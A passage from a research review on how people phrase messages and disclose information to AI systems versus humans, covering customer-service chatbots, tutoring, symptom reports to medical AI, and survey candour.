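With no notice, participants averaged 7.11 words per message and scored 2.74 for concern. The up-front notice raised these averages to 9.02 words and 3.66, and the step-in notice raised them to 10.61 words and 3.51. Participants still thought they were dealing mainly with a chatbot. On a scale from 1 (automated chatbot) to 7 (human employee), no group averaged above 3.27.

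The notices made people more concerned about the impression they gave, and people who were more concerned wrote in a more natural style. But this concern accounts for only about 36% of the up-front notice's effect. Gnewuch and colleagues divided that effect into a part that came through concern, 0.065 in their standardised units, and a remainder of 0.116.

They describe concern as fully explaining the effect of the up-front notice, because the rest of the effect was not statistically significant. But the rest was almost twice as large as the part that concern explained, and 288 people are too few to tell an effect of that size from zero. Participants also rated their concern after the chat, so some may have inferred it from how carefully they had written.

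The results for people who saw both notices also suggest that something else was involved. They wrote the longest messages, averaging 12.26 words, but were no more concerned about the impression they made (3.54) than people who saw only one notice. Gnewuch and colleagues found that seeing the other side as more competent or warmer could not explain the results. They suggest that a person's helpfulness may matter once that person has stepped in.

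They also propose telling customers that the human colleagues don't mind robotic messages, but they didn't try this. It would be a good test of their explanation, because if people write full sentences mainly to avoid seeming rude, this should make their messages shorter again.

### One tutor as human and as AI

A log doesn't show why customers chose their words. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) interviewed 27 students on introductory computer science courses right after two typed tutoring sessions on explaining what short pieces of Python code do. The students thought that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same researcher was behind both. About half had the "human" first.

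The tutor followed a common set of guidelines, with ready-made phrases for situations such as a correct or ambiguous answer. For the first ten students, the tutor knew which label was in use. After that, Vu and colleagues gave both tutors the same neutral account name, so the tutor no longer knew. They found no clear sign that this changed the tutor's behaviour.

Asked whether they had behaved differently with the two tutors, 14 students said no. The other students gave overlapping answers:

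- Nine were more sociable with the "human", for example by using more casual language.
- Eight made more direct and specific requests to the "AI". One of them kept questions short so that they would be clear.
- Seven expected a human to infer more of what they meant, so they were more explicit with the "AI".
- Three did the reverse. One organised their thoughts before writing to the "human" but expected the "AI" to do the organising.

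Doubts about the machine can make messages shorter or longer. Someone who thinks an AI may not understand a long sentence will simplify it, while someone who thinks it may miss the context will add some. This may be why studies of belief have reached different conclusions about message length.

One computer science student took care over spelling to make the answers easier for the "AI" to process. Hewitt and Beaver suspected customers of their virtual agent of the same habit, and the student still had it in 2025 or 2026, when it no longer served much purpose.

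Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human". One didn't want to overwhelm a person with questions but was comfortable sending the "AI" several messages at once. Others said the pressure made them try harder. These answers fit impression management, but they also suggest that worrying about the impression they make doesn't always lead people to give a fuller account, since it can make them keep a question to themselves as well as write a better sentence.

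All of this is what students said about their behaviour. Vu and colleagues compared the length and number of the tutor's messages but not of the students', so it isn't clear whether the students who described a strategy followed it, or whether the 14 who noticed no difference wrote the same way to both. If Reeves and Nass are right that people are unaware of treating computers socially, interviews will miss some of the effect.

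Vu and colleagues also didn't check whether students believed the labels. Several students said the "human" sounded like an AI, and one suspected that it was. Such doubts would shrink the differences between the two sessions.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to tell apart by their predictions for new situations than by how well they fit the results above. The table gives each explanation's predictions for two changes to the situation.

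| Explanation | If a person may also read the messages | If people come to think the machine is more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed ability of the listener | Less simplifying, if the person can correct misunderstandings | Messages become more like those to a person |
| Impression management | Fuller sentences and more courtesy | Little change |
| Saving effort | Little change | Less explanation, if the machine can fill the gaps |
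| Search-engine habit | Little change | Slow change with practice |

**Presumed ability.** People tailor their language to their listener, which linguists call audience design. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues explain in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (2010) that speakers judge what listeners will understand from the group they belong to and from what they have already said or understood. An Edinburgh resident might mention the Scott Monument by name to a neighbour but describe it to a visitor. People also adopt a foreigner's odd expressions, such as "the chair that can go back and forth" for a rocking chair, if the foreigner has trouble with the usual word.

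Researchers can use this copying of words to test why people adjust to machines. Suppose a partner calls a seat a "couch" and you would normally say "sofa". If you say "couch" automatically, because you have just heard it, it shouldn't matter whether the partner is a computer. If you copy the word to be polite or friendly, you should do so no more with a computer than with a person, and perhaps less. But if you copy it because the partner may not know "sofa", you should do so more with a computer, and most of all with a basic one.

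In five experiments reported in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011), participants took turns with a partner naming pictures and picking out the picture the partner had described. The partner's responses all came from a script. People repeated the partner's words more when they thought it was a computer than when they thought it was human. They also repeated a computer's words more when it was presented as less capable.

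Other experiments have not found this. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken tasks in which people copied the words and grammar of computers and humans equally. The sound of the computer's voice also made no difference, although people in a preliminary study had rated a robotic voice less competent than a more human-sounding one. In *Syntactic alignment between computers and people* (2003), people strongly tended to repeat the grammatical form of their partner's last sentence, whether they thought the partner was a human or a computer.

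Copying grammar, then, looks largely automatic. The results for words conflict, and the difference between speech and typing can't explain this, because Branigan and colleagues found their effect in both. The results may conflict because Branigan and colleagues presented some computers as less capable, while the other experiments left people to judge a computer's ability from its voice. A robotic voice may be a weaker hint that a computer knows few words.

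The evidence from longer conversations is also mixed. Amalberti and colleagues favoured presumed ability as the explanation, as did the seven students who spelled things out for an "AI". But the students in the desert experiment rated the supposed computer and the supposed person as equally expert, and still wrote 25% more to the person. This doesn't rule out presumed ability, because expertise in survival isn't the same as understanding language, but it makes presumed ability an unlikely explanation for the extra compliments and commands.

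People's assumptions about what a machine can do may also go beyond language. Some doubt that it will take their particular circumstances into account, a worry known as uniqueness neglect. This worry affects the detail they give more than their wording.

Impression management best explains the telecommunications experiment, where one sentence about a human colleague led people to write fuller messages to the same chatbot. It can also explain why people are courteous, and why they may admit more to a machine if they don't expect it to judge them.

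Wanting to look good doesn't explain hostility well, though. The assertive students who thought they were talking to a person and called that person's arguments wrong did not seem to be trying to do that. The broader idea that people try to establish a relationship with a human partner, including who is in charge, can explain the compliments, the commands and the sarcasm.

People may write shorter messages to a chatbot to save effort, since typing is work and a greeting doesn't help the chatbot find a bill. They may want to save effort with any partner but feel free to do so only when nobody would mind. In that case, saving effort and impression management are parts of one explanation, because people would keep messages short unless concern about what others think led them to write more.

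Saving effort alone can't explain why a notice about a human colleague makes people write more. It does explain why people write more when the task requires it. For example, Shao and colleagues found that people made more precise requests to Claude for high-stakes work.

People may write to chatbots as they would to a search engine out of habit. Gnewuch and colleagues note that messages to chatbots often resemble search queries. In their online experiment, people who used customer service chatbots more often wrote in a less natural style. But regular users also knew what the chatbots of the time could understand, so they may have been adapting sensibly.

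Habit from using search engines can't be the original cause, because the callers studied by Amalberti and colleagues simplified their speech by 1993, before most people had used one. The habit isn't fixed either, since one sentence in a greeting lengthened customers' messages by 23%. But customers who saw that sentence still averaged fewer than nine words per message, so habit may affect how people write in chat windows in general.

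### What should change as people learn what AI can do

People's tendency to simplify their language to help the machine should weaken first. If they copy a computer's words because it may not know others, they have no reason to do so with a language model that understands "sofa", "couch" and "settee". Blevins's results fit this, since ChatGPT's users picked up its nouns only slightly more than people in conversation picked up each other's. But his study didn't vary what people believed about ChatGPT. Ostrand and Berger (2024) found almost no research on people copying a language model's words in this way, and most experiments on a machine's presumed ability used much simpler systems.

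People's beliefs may also lag well behind the technology. Seven of the students in Vu and colleagues' sessions still expected an AI to need more help than a human, although language models could already process full prose by then. Search-engine habits will probably fade slowly too, since the Copilot users Hicke and Tomlinson followed changed their sentence length only a little.

Impression management should change much less, because it depends on whether anyone is there to impress. Zhang and Yu's comparison is consistent with this, because politeness showed the widest gap even though the chatbot used a language model. But they have no earlier data from the same company, so it is unclear whether the gap in grammar used to be larger.

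A better AI could even make people want to save more effort. Three students in Vu and colleagues' study already explained less to the "AI" than to the "human", and more people may do so as they learn how much a model can infer. Explaining less works well as long as the model can infer what is missing. It can guess from "wrong bill" that a customer wants a correction, but not that the company charged her twice for roaming.

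## Do people leave out details when they describe symptoms to an AI?

People seem to write slightly less useful accounts of their symptoms for an AI than for a doctor, at least when they write a single report with no follow-up questions. The direct evidence is one 2026 experiment in which most people described an illness they didn't have. A larger trial shows that incomplete accounts can lead to bad advice, though they were only part of the reason participants did badly.

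### Writing for a chatbot or a doctor

Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde, psychologists in Würzburg, led the experiment with colleagues from several Berlin hospitals and the University of Cambridge. They asked 500 people to write reports of an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms. Participants believed that either an AI chatbot or a doctor would read their reports.

According to the University of Würzburg, symptom reports written for a chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency than those written for a doctor. They were also 10.5% shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6.

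The missing 27 characters amount to about five English words. They could be "Hello doctor, and thank you", which doesn't help anyone judge urgency, or they could include "sudden, worst ever", which may be the most important detail in a headache report. The university treats the shorter length as a direct sign of lost detail, but the difference in length would be the same in both cases. The suitability findings are better evidence, although the university doesn't say how much suitability dropped, so it is unclear whether most of the chatbot reports were a little vaguer or a few were much worse.

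The researchers think the difference is large enough to matter in practice, because even a very good AI can't assess a patient correctly without the essential facts. But the average length of the reports doesn't measure how many of them left out an essential fact.

One weakness of the experiment is its use of imagined illness. Someone who pretends to have a headache has to invent the details, and may put more effort into this for a doctor. The effect also appeared among participants who really had the symptoms at the time, which makes it harder to attribute to pretending. But their treatment didn't depend on what they wrote, so they had much less reason to mention everything than someone frightened by a headache at two in the morning.

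The experiment also measured only what people volunteered in one written report. A doctor would normally reply with questions, and so would some chatbots. The gap might close once an AI asks how the headache started, or it might persist if people also give an AI shorter answers.

If people write less about their symptoms to a chatbot than to a doctor, the reason might be that the doctor is human or that the doctor has medical training. They might also write less to a human receptionist. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a group who write to a receptionist, or to a chatbot they believe is as accurate as a doctor.

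### Why might people tell an AI less?

Kunde's main explanation is uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will treat you as a standard case. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) used this idea to explain why people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. People who saw themselves as more unusual were more reluctant. The reluctance disappeared when the care was for someone else, when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

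Longoni and her colleagues measured whether people wanted care from an AI, not what they would tell it. Someone who expects a chatbot to match symptoms against a standard list may see no point in adding that their headache began while they were lifting weights. Another person with the same expectation might stress the weights so that the machine can't overlook them, much as some of the students in Vu and colleagues' study spelled things out for an "AI". Uniqueness neglect, the worry that a machine will miss a person's particular circumstances, is also a rather poor explanation for how people describe imagined illnesses, because someone who invents a headache has no such circumstances to miss.

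The University of Würzburg says uniqueness neglect is a likely reason for the shorter reports but describes no test of this explanation. The 2019 results suggest ways to test it. If uniqueness neglect is the cause, people who describe a stranger's symptoms should write equally full reports for a chatbot and a doctor. Reports for a chatbot should also improve when people know a doctor will make the final decision.

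The evidence on that last prediction is mixed. *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology* summarises earlier work by Reis and colleagues, in which people trusted the same medical advice less if they thought it came from an AI, whether alone or working with a doctor. A doctor's involvement may therefore not always remove the doubt.

Experience with chatbots could weaken uniqueness neglect, the concern that an AI will overlook what is particular to one's own case. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people who used ChatGPT or a symptom app trusted the advice more, and were more likely to rely on it, when it fitted the situation they had described. If a chatbot's advice takes account of a detail such as weightlifting, the user has a reason to mention similar details next time.

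The university also suggests that people may doubt an AI's diagnostic ability or worry about their privacy, again without describing a test. Concern about privacy is a common reason for avoiding medical AI, and *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* lists it alongside the fear of not getting treatment suited to one's own condition. But this concern should affect some details more than others. Respondents in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of a sexual health chatbot, were more comfortable sharing sensitive health information with a chatbot than details that could identify them. People worried about privacy may therefore leave out their name and address, which a nurse rarely needs to judge urgency, but still describe their pain in full. Stigmatised symptoms may be different, because some people may find them easier to mention to a machine.

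### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether people get useful medical advice from a chatbot. Their trial, run from Oxford, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten written scenarios. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain.

Three groups discussed their scenario with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants then named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted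 as correct if it named at least one condition on the list.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone and in conversation.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model named one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
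| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 56.3% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The conversations took place between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old.

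### How much of the gap came from incomplete accounts?

In one trial, models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they read the whole scenario, but only 68.6% of the time when they depended on what a participant told them. At least another 34 percentage points were lost between the chat and the final answer, because participants often left out a relevant condition that the model had already mentioned. By these figures, the drop of about 26 points from relying on participants' descriptions was less than half of the total loss.

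*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from non-experts. But a more complete account can't help people who already have the right answer on the screen and don't use it.

Even the 26 points aren't all due to missing details. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models also misread messages. One, for example, focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem.

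To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to the model's questions. The other nine, 30% of the sample, never did. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

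In one published example about gallstones, the participant told Command R+ about the pain but not where it was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the diagnosis. Another participant seems to have held information back so they could check the model's suggestions against it later.

The participants had read every fact they needed, mixed with irrelevant ones about the patient's studies, diet and habits. Part of their difficulty was probably knowing which facts to pass on. Real patients have the same difficulty, and must also notice their symptoms.

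A good interviewer would help people give details they might otherwise leave out. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) found that widely used models were weak at structuring conversations with people acting out medical scenarios, and that this weakness was more apparent in longer conversations.

Participants then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

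The gap for urgency was much smaller. Models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, a difference of about 12 points. The models had less accuracy to lose, since they got more than four in ten cases wrong even when given the full scenario. The Würzburg experiment was also about urgency, so the drop from 95% to under 35% is a poor guide to how much its shorter reports would reduce accuracy.

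The trial also had no group who described their scenario to a doctor, so it can't show that people told the chatbots less than they would have told a person. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, which is one reason doctors ask questions.

### What newer studies add

No one seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with current models. The closest study from 2026 is SymptomAI, in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described real symptoms to an AI. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the AI. One let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis.

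The researchers counted the AI as correct if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a clinician. The four versions that drew out more information were 27.6% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. This is good evidence that people with real symptoms often don't volunteer everything an AI could use. But the study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, and didn't compare what people tell an AI with what they tell a doctor.

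A smaller study tested a Google chatbot with 98 real patients at one hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every chat and corrected or added to at most six. That suggests most patients gave the AI a usable account, but this study had no comparison group either.

Newer models have more medical knowledge than those in the Oxford trial, but they don't always point out when an account is incomplete. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested this by removing the second half of the user's last message. One shortened message broke off after a request for a three-month plan for mild postpartum depression. GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed plan without acknowledging that important information might be missing.

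AI tools can also misjudge urgency when the description of symptoms is complete. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, and the tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing and lung problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but it too underestimated the urgency of some cases.

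### A headache with one fact missing

Two participants in the Oxford trial had to imagine being the same 20-year-old student, who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which is an emergency.

Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

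Bean and colleagues present this as an example of a model giving inconsistent answers to similar messages. That is probably part of the explanation, because a language model can give different advice in response to the same message. The advice to lie down was also poor given what the message said. The doctors' list of relevant conditions included meningitis, which can cause a stiff neck and sensitivity to light and needs urgent treatment. Still, "suddenly" was the most important difference between the two accounts, and a better model would have asked about it.

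A missing detail matters even more when the report contains no other warning signs. "Bad headache since last night, painkillers aren't helping" could describe many harmless headaches, and advice to rest or see a doctor in the next few days might be reasonable. "Sudden headache last night, worst ever, painkillers aren't helping" is only one word longer, but it makes a brain bleed a serious possibility, so the person should get emergency care.

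This example, with invented numbers, shows how much a single fact can change the risk. Suppose that 100,000 patients report a headache and 100 of them have a bleed. Of those 100, 90 have a sudden headache that is the worst of their lives, as do 2% of the other patients.

| What the AI knows about the headache | People with a bleed | People without | Risk of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and worst ever | 90 | 1,998 | 1 in 23 |
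| Not sudden and worst ever | 10 | 97,902 | 1 in 9,791 |
| Nothing either way | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |

Now suppose that someone with a sudden, worst-ever headache writes only "bad headache". If the AI takes the silence to mean that the headache was not sudden, it will put the risk at about 1 in 9,800 when it is really 1 in 23, an error of more than 400 times. If it treats the fact as unknown, it will start from about 1 in 1,000 and have a good reason to ask. (The figure of 1 in 1,000 assumes that people with and without this kind of headache are equally likely to leave the fact out.)

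### When is a shorter report a worse one?

A shorter report is worse if it leaves out a fact that would change the decision and that the AI can't get another way. By that standard, many short reports are good enough. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested AI models that give a probability for each level of urgency instead of writing an answer. The models had to recognise emergencies early from only basic facts about the person, the main complaints, risk factors and answers to questions about warning signs.

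From this, the best model could tell emergencies from other cases fairly well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, it would rate the emergency as higher risk 87% of the time. For about half of users, it could determine whether they had an emergency, with a 5% margin of error. A few well-chosen facts would be enough for those users, but the rest would need to say more. The warning signs came from answers to questions, so the result doesn't mean that the few facts people volunteer would be enough.

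How much a missing symptom matters also depends on what else is known. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one type of information at a time from written medical cases and measured how often a language model still reached the right diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without the symptoms and by 19.8 without the laboratory results. Someone typing at home usually has no laboratory results, so missing symptoms may matter more for them than the 7.2-point drop suggests.

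Diagnosis at a first consultation depends heavily on the patient's account. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted.

Blunt messages did no measurable harm in customer service, where Zhang and Yu found no significant difference in informativeness. This may be partly because customers often know what a company needs, such as a date and an amount, and can drop everything else. Patients may not know that how fast a headache came on matters more than how long they have had it, so they can easily leave out important details.

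A short first message does little harm if the AI asks for the missing details. If someone writes only "bad headache", the AI can ask whether it came on suddenly, which takes a few seconds to answer. If it lists painkillers instead, someone whose headache did come on suddenly may not learn that they need urgent care.

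## When do people tell a machine more than they would tell a person?

People are most likely to tell a machine more than they would tell a person when a question is direct, the true answer is embarrassing and nobody seems to be watching. Surveys provide good evidence for this. The evidence from conversations is weaker, and several experiments have found no difference. When people imagined a mental health consultation, they were more willing to confide in a doctor in the same room than in a chatbot.

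### Sensitive questions in surveys

Survey researchers have long worried that people hide stigmatised behaviour from interviewers. One solution is the audio computer-assisted self-interview, in which a computer plays recorded questions and people enter their answers instead of saying them aloud.

*Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* reviews 20 studies of audio computer-assisted self-interviewing (ACASI) in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, which most often compared it with face-to-face interviews. People were more likely to tell the computer about forced sex, multiple partners and sex in exchange for money or goods. For condom use and anal sex, the direction of the difference varied.

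More reports aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Five comparisons in the review checked people's answers against biological markers. Three found no significant difference in accuracy, one found that answers given to the computer were less accurate, and one found that answers given to the interviewer were.

The largest differences come from the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males in the United States. Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to answer either on paper or by audio computer. Estimated rates of sex between males, injection drug use and sexual contact with people who inject drugs were at least three times as high among those who used the computer.

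Both groups filled in their own answers, so this was not a comparison with an interviewer. Paper may have felt less private because a ticked box stays on the page. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier review by Weisband and Kiesler, who thought computers gave people an illusion of privacy because answers seemed to disappear into the machine.

Mistakes can also inflate estimates of rare behaviour. Suppose 10 boys in 1,000 have injected drugs and all admit it. If 2% of the other 990 press the wrong key or answer as a joke, about 30 boys will seem to have injected drugs, three times the true number. Researchers can rule this out only if they know the true answers. *More is not always better* describes a survey in which Kreuter and colleagues asked university alumni about poor grades by telephone interviewer, automated voice or website, and could check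 the answers against the university's records. The paper names the absence of an interviewer as one of the most promising ways to get truthful answers to sensitive questions.

For most questions, the way people are asked makes little difference to their answers. *Using the Web to Collect Data on Sensitive Behaviours* compared the answers people gave in a British survey of sexual behaviour with the answers they later gave online. Answering online affected the results for about a third of the questions, generally by increasing reports of sensitive behaviour, but more than 90% of individual answers stayed the same. Answers changed about as often when an interviewer had first asked the question aloud as when people had entered the answer themselves.

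Using a computer can reduce candour if other people can see the screen. In *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting*, 368 pupils in Minnesota answered questions about drugs, crime, abuse and self-harm on paper or on computers. Pupils who used paper reported most of these more often, and the computer users who sat closest to other pupils reported the least.

Interviewers seem to have a similar effect on answers about mental health. *Mode Effects Between Telephone and Web Interviews* cites research in which people reported fewer depressive symptoms when an interviewer was directly involved than when they answered anonymously online. But an online questionnaire doesn't reply, so this research doesn't show how much people will tell a chatbot.

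### A virtual interviewer under two labels

In the best-known experiment on conversation, led by the psychologist Gale Lucas at the University of Southern California, people talked aloud to SimSensei, an animated interviewer on a screen. It asked questions such as how easily they got a good night's sleep, and it nodded, smiled and made sympathetic remarks.

The researchers told some people that the interviewer used artificial intelligence. They told the others that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose what the interviewer said. In reality, a hidden person controlled some of the interviews in each group, and software ran the rest.

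Gratch and colleagues found that people who thought the interviewer was automated scored lower for fear of being judged than those who thought a person was in control (16.54 against 18.61). They also scored lower for impression management (56.29 against 59.76), which the researchers measured partly by whether people agreed with statements such as "I never regret my decisions". Whether a person or software was actually in control made no difference to either score.

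The effect on fear was probably smaller than the paper suggests. Gratch and colleagues report an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. At that size, a random person from the "automated" group would be less afraid than a random person from the "human" group about 61% of the time. The difference in impression management was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

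The study had 239 participants, but the researchers also excluded 21 sessions because the hidden operator had learned which label was in use, and about 64 other people who answered incorrectly when asked who controlled the interviewer. The results may therefore not apply to people who doubt what they are told.

The "human" label also described an unusual situation, in which an unseen stranger was watching. One participant complained about the people in the other room: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment therefore shows that people are less afraid of an automated interviewer than of a hidden observer, but it doesn't show how either compares with a doctor the patient can see.

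A second paper on the experiment, led by Lucas, looked at what people said as well as how they felt. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) reports that people revealed more sensitive information in their open answers when they believed the interviewer was automated. USC Today, the university's news service, describes these people as more honest about their symptoms, but establishing that would require an independent record of the symptoms.

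### Experiments that found no difference

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) found no such effect when people typed to a partner about their feelings. Participants discussed either a personal concern or their schedule for the day. The partner was always a hidden human, but the researchers told some participants it was a chatbot. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho writes that people revealed just as much to the supposed chatbot as to a partner they believed was human. Talking about feelings also helped them just as much with either partner.

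The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. It had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, or about 49 for each label. With groups of that size, an effect as large as the one on fear in the SimSensei experiment would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Ho's (2018) dissertation also reports that what people revealed did sometimes depend on the partner's identity.

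*Digital Confessions* (Croes, Antheunis and colleagues, 2024), a larger experiment with 286 people, compared a chatbot with a human partner. Participants feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and rated what they had revealed as equally intimate. Only how anonymous they felt directly affected intimacy.

In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the share of self-disclosing words was also almost the same whether the partner was labelled an AI (34.14%) or a human (34.05%). Answers to the supposed AI were shorter, so they contained fewer such words (about 62 instead of 68), but neither the share nor the count measures how candid people were.

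PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment that found the opposite of the SimSensei result. Its 22 participants revealed more to a chatbot that the researchers had introduced as human, though some may still have suspected it was a bot. With so few participants, the result is only a reason to be careful about assuming that a machine label always makes people disclose more.

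### An imagined mental health consultation

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that people confide more in machines. The researchers asked 373 people to imagine a consultation that began with the patient feeling disconnected from friends and family and ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?"

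The consultation was worded the same for everyone. One group imagined it taking place in person, another saw it as a chat on a phone with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and a third saw the same chat with "MindGuideBot", which was labeled as an AI. Participants then rated how likely they would be to reveal private mental health information and how unconstrained they felt.

| | Face to face | Doctor by computer | Chatbot |
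|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 98 | 141 | 134 |
| Willingness to reveal information | 4.78 | 4.23 | 3.85 |
| Feeling free of constraint | 4.76 | 4.52 | 4.44 |
| Belief that the partner was a machine (1 to 7) | 3.10 | 5.12 | 5.92 |

People were significantly less willing to confide in the chatbot than in a doctor in the room, by 0.93 points. But they were also 0.55 points less willing to confide in a doctor by computer than in a doctor in the room. The remaining difference, between the doctor by computer and the chatbot, was not statistically significant (p = 0.15) and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.83 points in the doctor's favour to 0.09 in the chatbot's.

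According to the abstract, people were significantly less willing to reveal information to chatbots than to humans. This is true only of the comparison with a doctor in the room, where the channel differs as well as the partner.

A bigger problem is that people who saw the chat with Dr. Doe also tended to think they were dealing with a machine, scoring 5.12 out of 7 against 5.92 for the chatbot (last row of the table). The typed chat and cartoonish name may not have been very convincing. Because the two groups had fairly similar beliefs, the experiment can't isolate the effect of believing the partner is a machine. If the doctor had been more believable, the gap between the groups might have been wider.

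The participants also had nothing real to confess. Someone who has never heard voices can answer the last question without embarrassment, and may say they would tell a doctor anything. Fear of judgement matters most to people with something to hide, so the study may have missed a machine's main advantage.

Even so, the results count against the claim that chatbots make people feel freer to talk. The chatbot had the lowest "free of constraint" score of the three, though the differences were not significant. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that distrust, privacy worries and a lack of genuine understanding discourage people from talking freely, but they measured none of these. People may also expect a chatbot to judge them, for example by deciding what is wrong with them before hearing the whole story.

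### Can a machine increase candour but reduce detail?

These findings might be consistent with the shorter symptom reports from the Würzburg experiment if talking to a machine has two opposite effects on what people disclose. People may fear its judgement less, which makes embarrassing facts easier to admit. They may also expect less benefit from explaining things to it, which makes ordinary details seem less worth typing.

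Suppose that people mention a fact only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the downside. The table applies this rule to two facts about a headache, using invented numbers. The patient thinks a chatbot is half as likely as a doctor to make good use of either fact.

| Fact | Listener | Expected benefit | Effort | Fear of judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It began while lifting weights (not asked) | Doctor | 10 | 6 | 0 | Mentions it |
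| It began while lifting weights (not asked) | Chatbot | 5 | 6 | 0 | Leaves it out |
| It began after taking cocaine (asked directly) | Doctor | 10 | 1 | 12 | Hides it |
| It began after taking cocaine (asked directly) | Chatbot | 5 | 1 | 2 | Admits it |

The patient tells the doctor only about the weights and the chatbot only about the cocaine. Disclosing the cocaine also takes less effort because the chatbot has asked about it, so the patient only has to answer "yes". If the chatbot hadn't asked, and typing the fact had taken as much effort as mentioning the weights, the patient would have kept quiet about the cocaine too.

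The survey results fit this explanation well. Survey questions are direct and often sensitive, and the answers are short, so using a computer can make people much more candid with little loss of detail. The headache reports in Würzburg were the reverse, since people had little to be ashamed of and had to decide for themselves what to include.

The experiments on conversation are less helpful. Lower fear in the SimSensei experiment fits the first half of the explanation, and shorter answers in Kleinert and colleagues' study fit the second. Croes and colleagues come closest to showing both at once, because people feared the chatbot less but also trusted it less, and revealed about the same amount. But trusting someone isn't the same as expecting them to make good use of a detail. Only anonymity directly affected what people revealed, so lower fear may have had little effect by itself.

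Other results don't fit this explanation. Alsaad and colleagues' participants felt no freer with a chatbot, which contradicts its first step. If the explanation is right, Ho and her colleagues should have found people more open about their feelings with the supposed chatbot and perhaps less detailed about their schedules. They found no difference in how much people revealed, though their experiment was small. Zhang and Yu found that customers' messages to chatbots were about as informative as those to people, which doesn't fit the second half of the explanation.

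The explanation is plausible and would account for the difference between surveys and symptom reports, but it hasn't been properly tested. None of these experiments counted both embarrassing admissions and useful details while changing only the label.

People may write longer but less candid messages when they are told that a human is involved. Gnewuch and colleagues' customers wrote more when they saw an up-front notice about a human colleague. In the SimSensei experiment, people who saw a similar "human" label were more afraid of being judged. Such a notice might therefore lead someone to describe a rash more fully but leave out how they think they caught it.

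### Who else might read it?

Even a chatbot that doesn't judge people can keep a record of what they say, and they may worry that an employer, an insurer or a relative will see it and judge them. In the table, an extra penalty of 4 for this worry would be enough to make the patient hide the cocaine from the chatbot as well.

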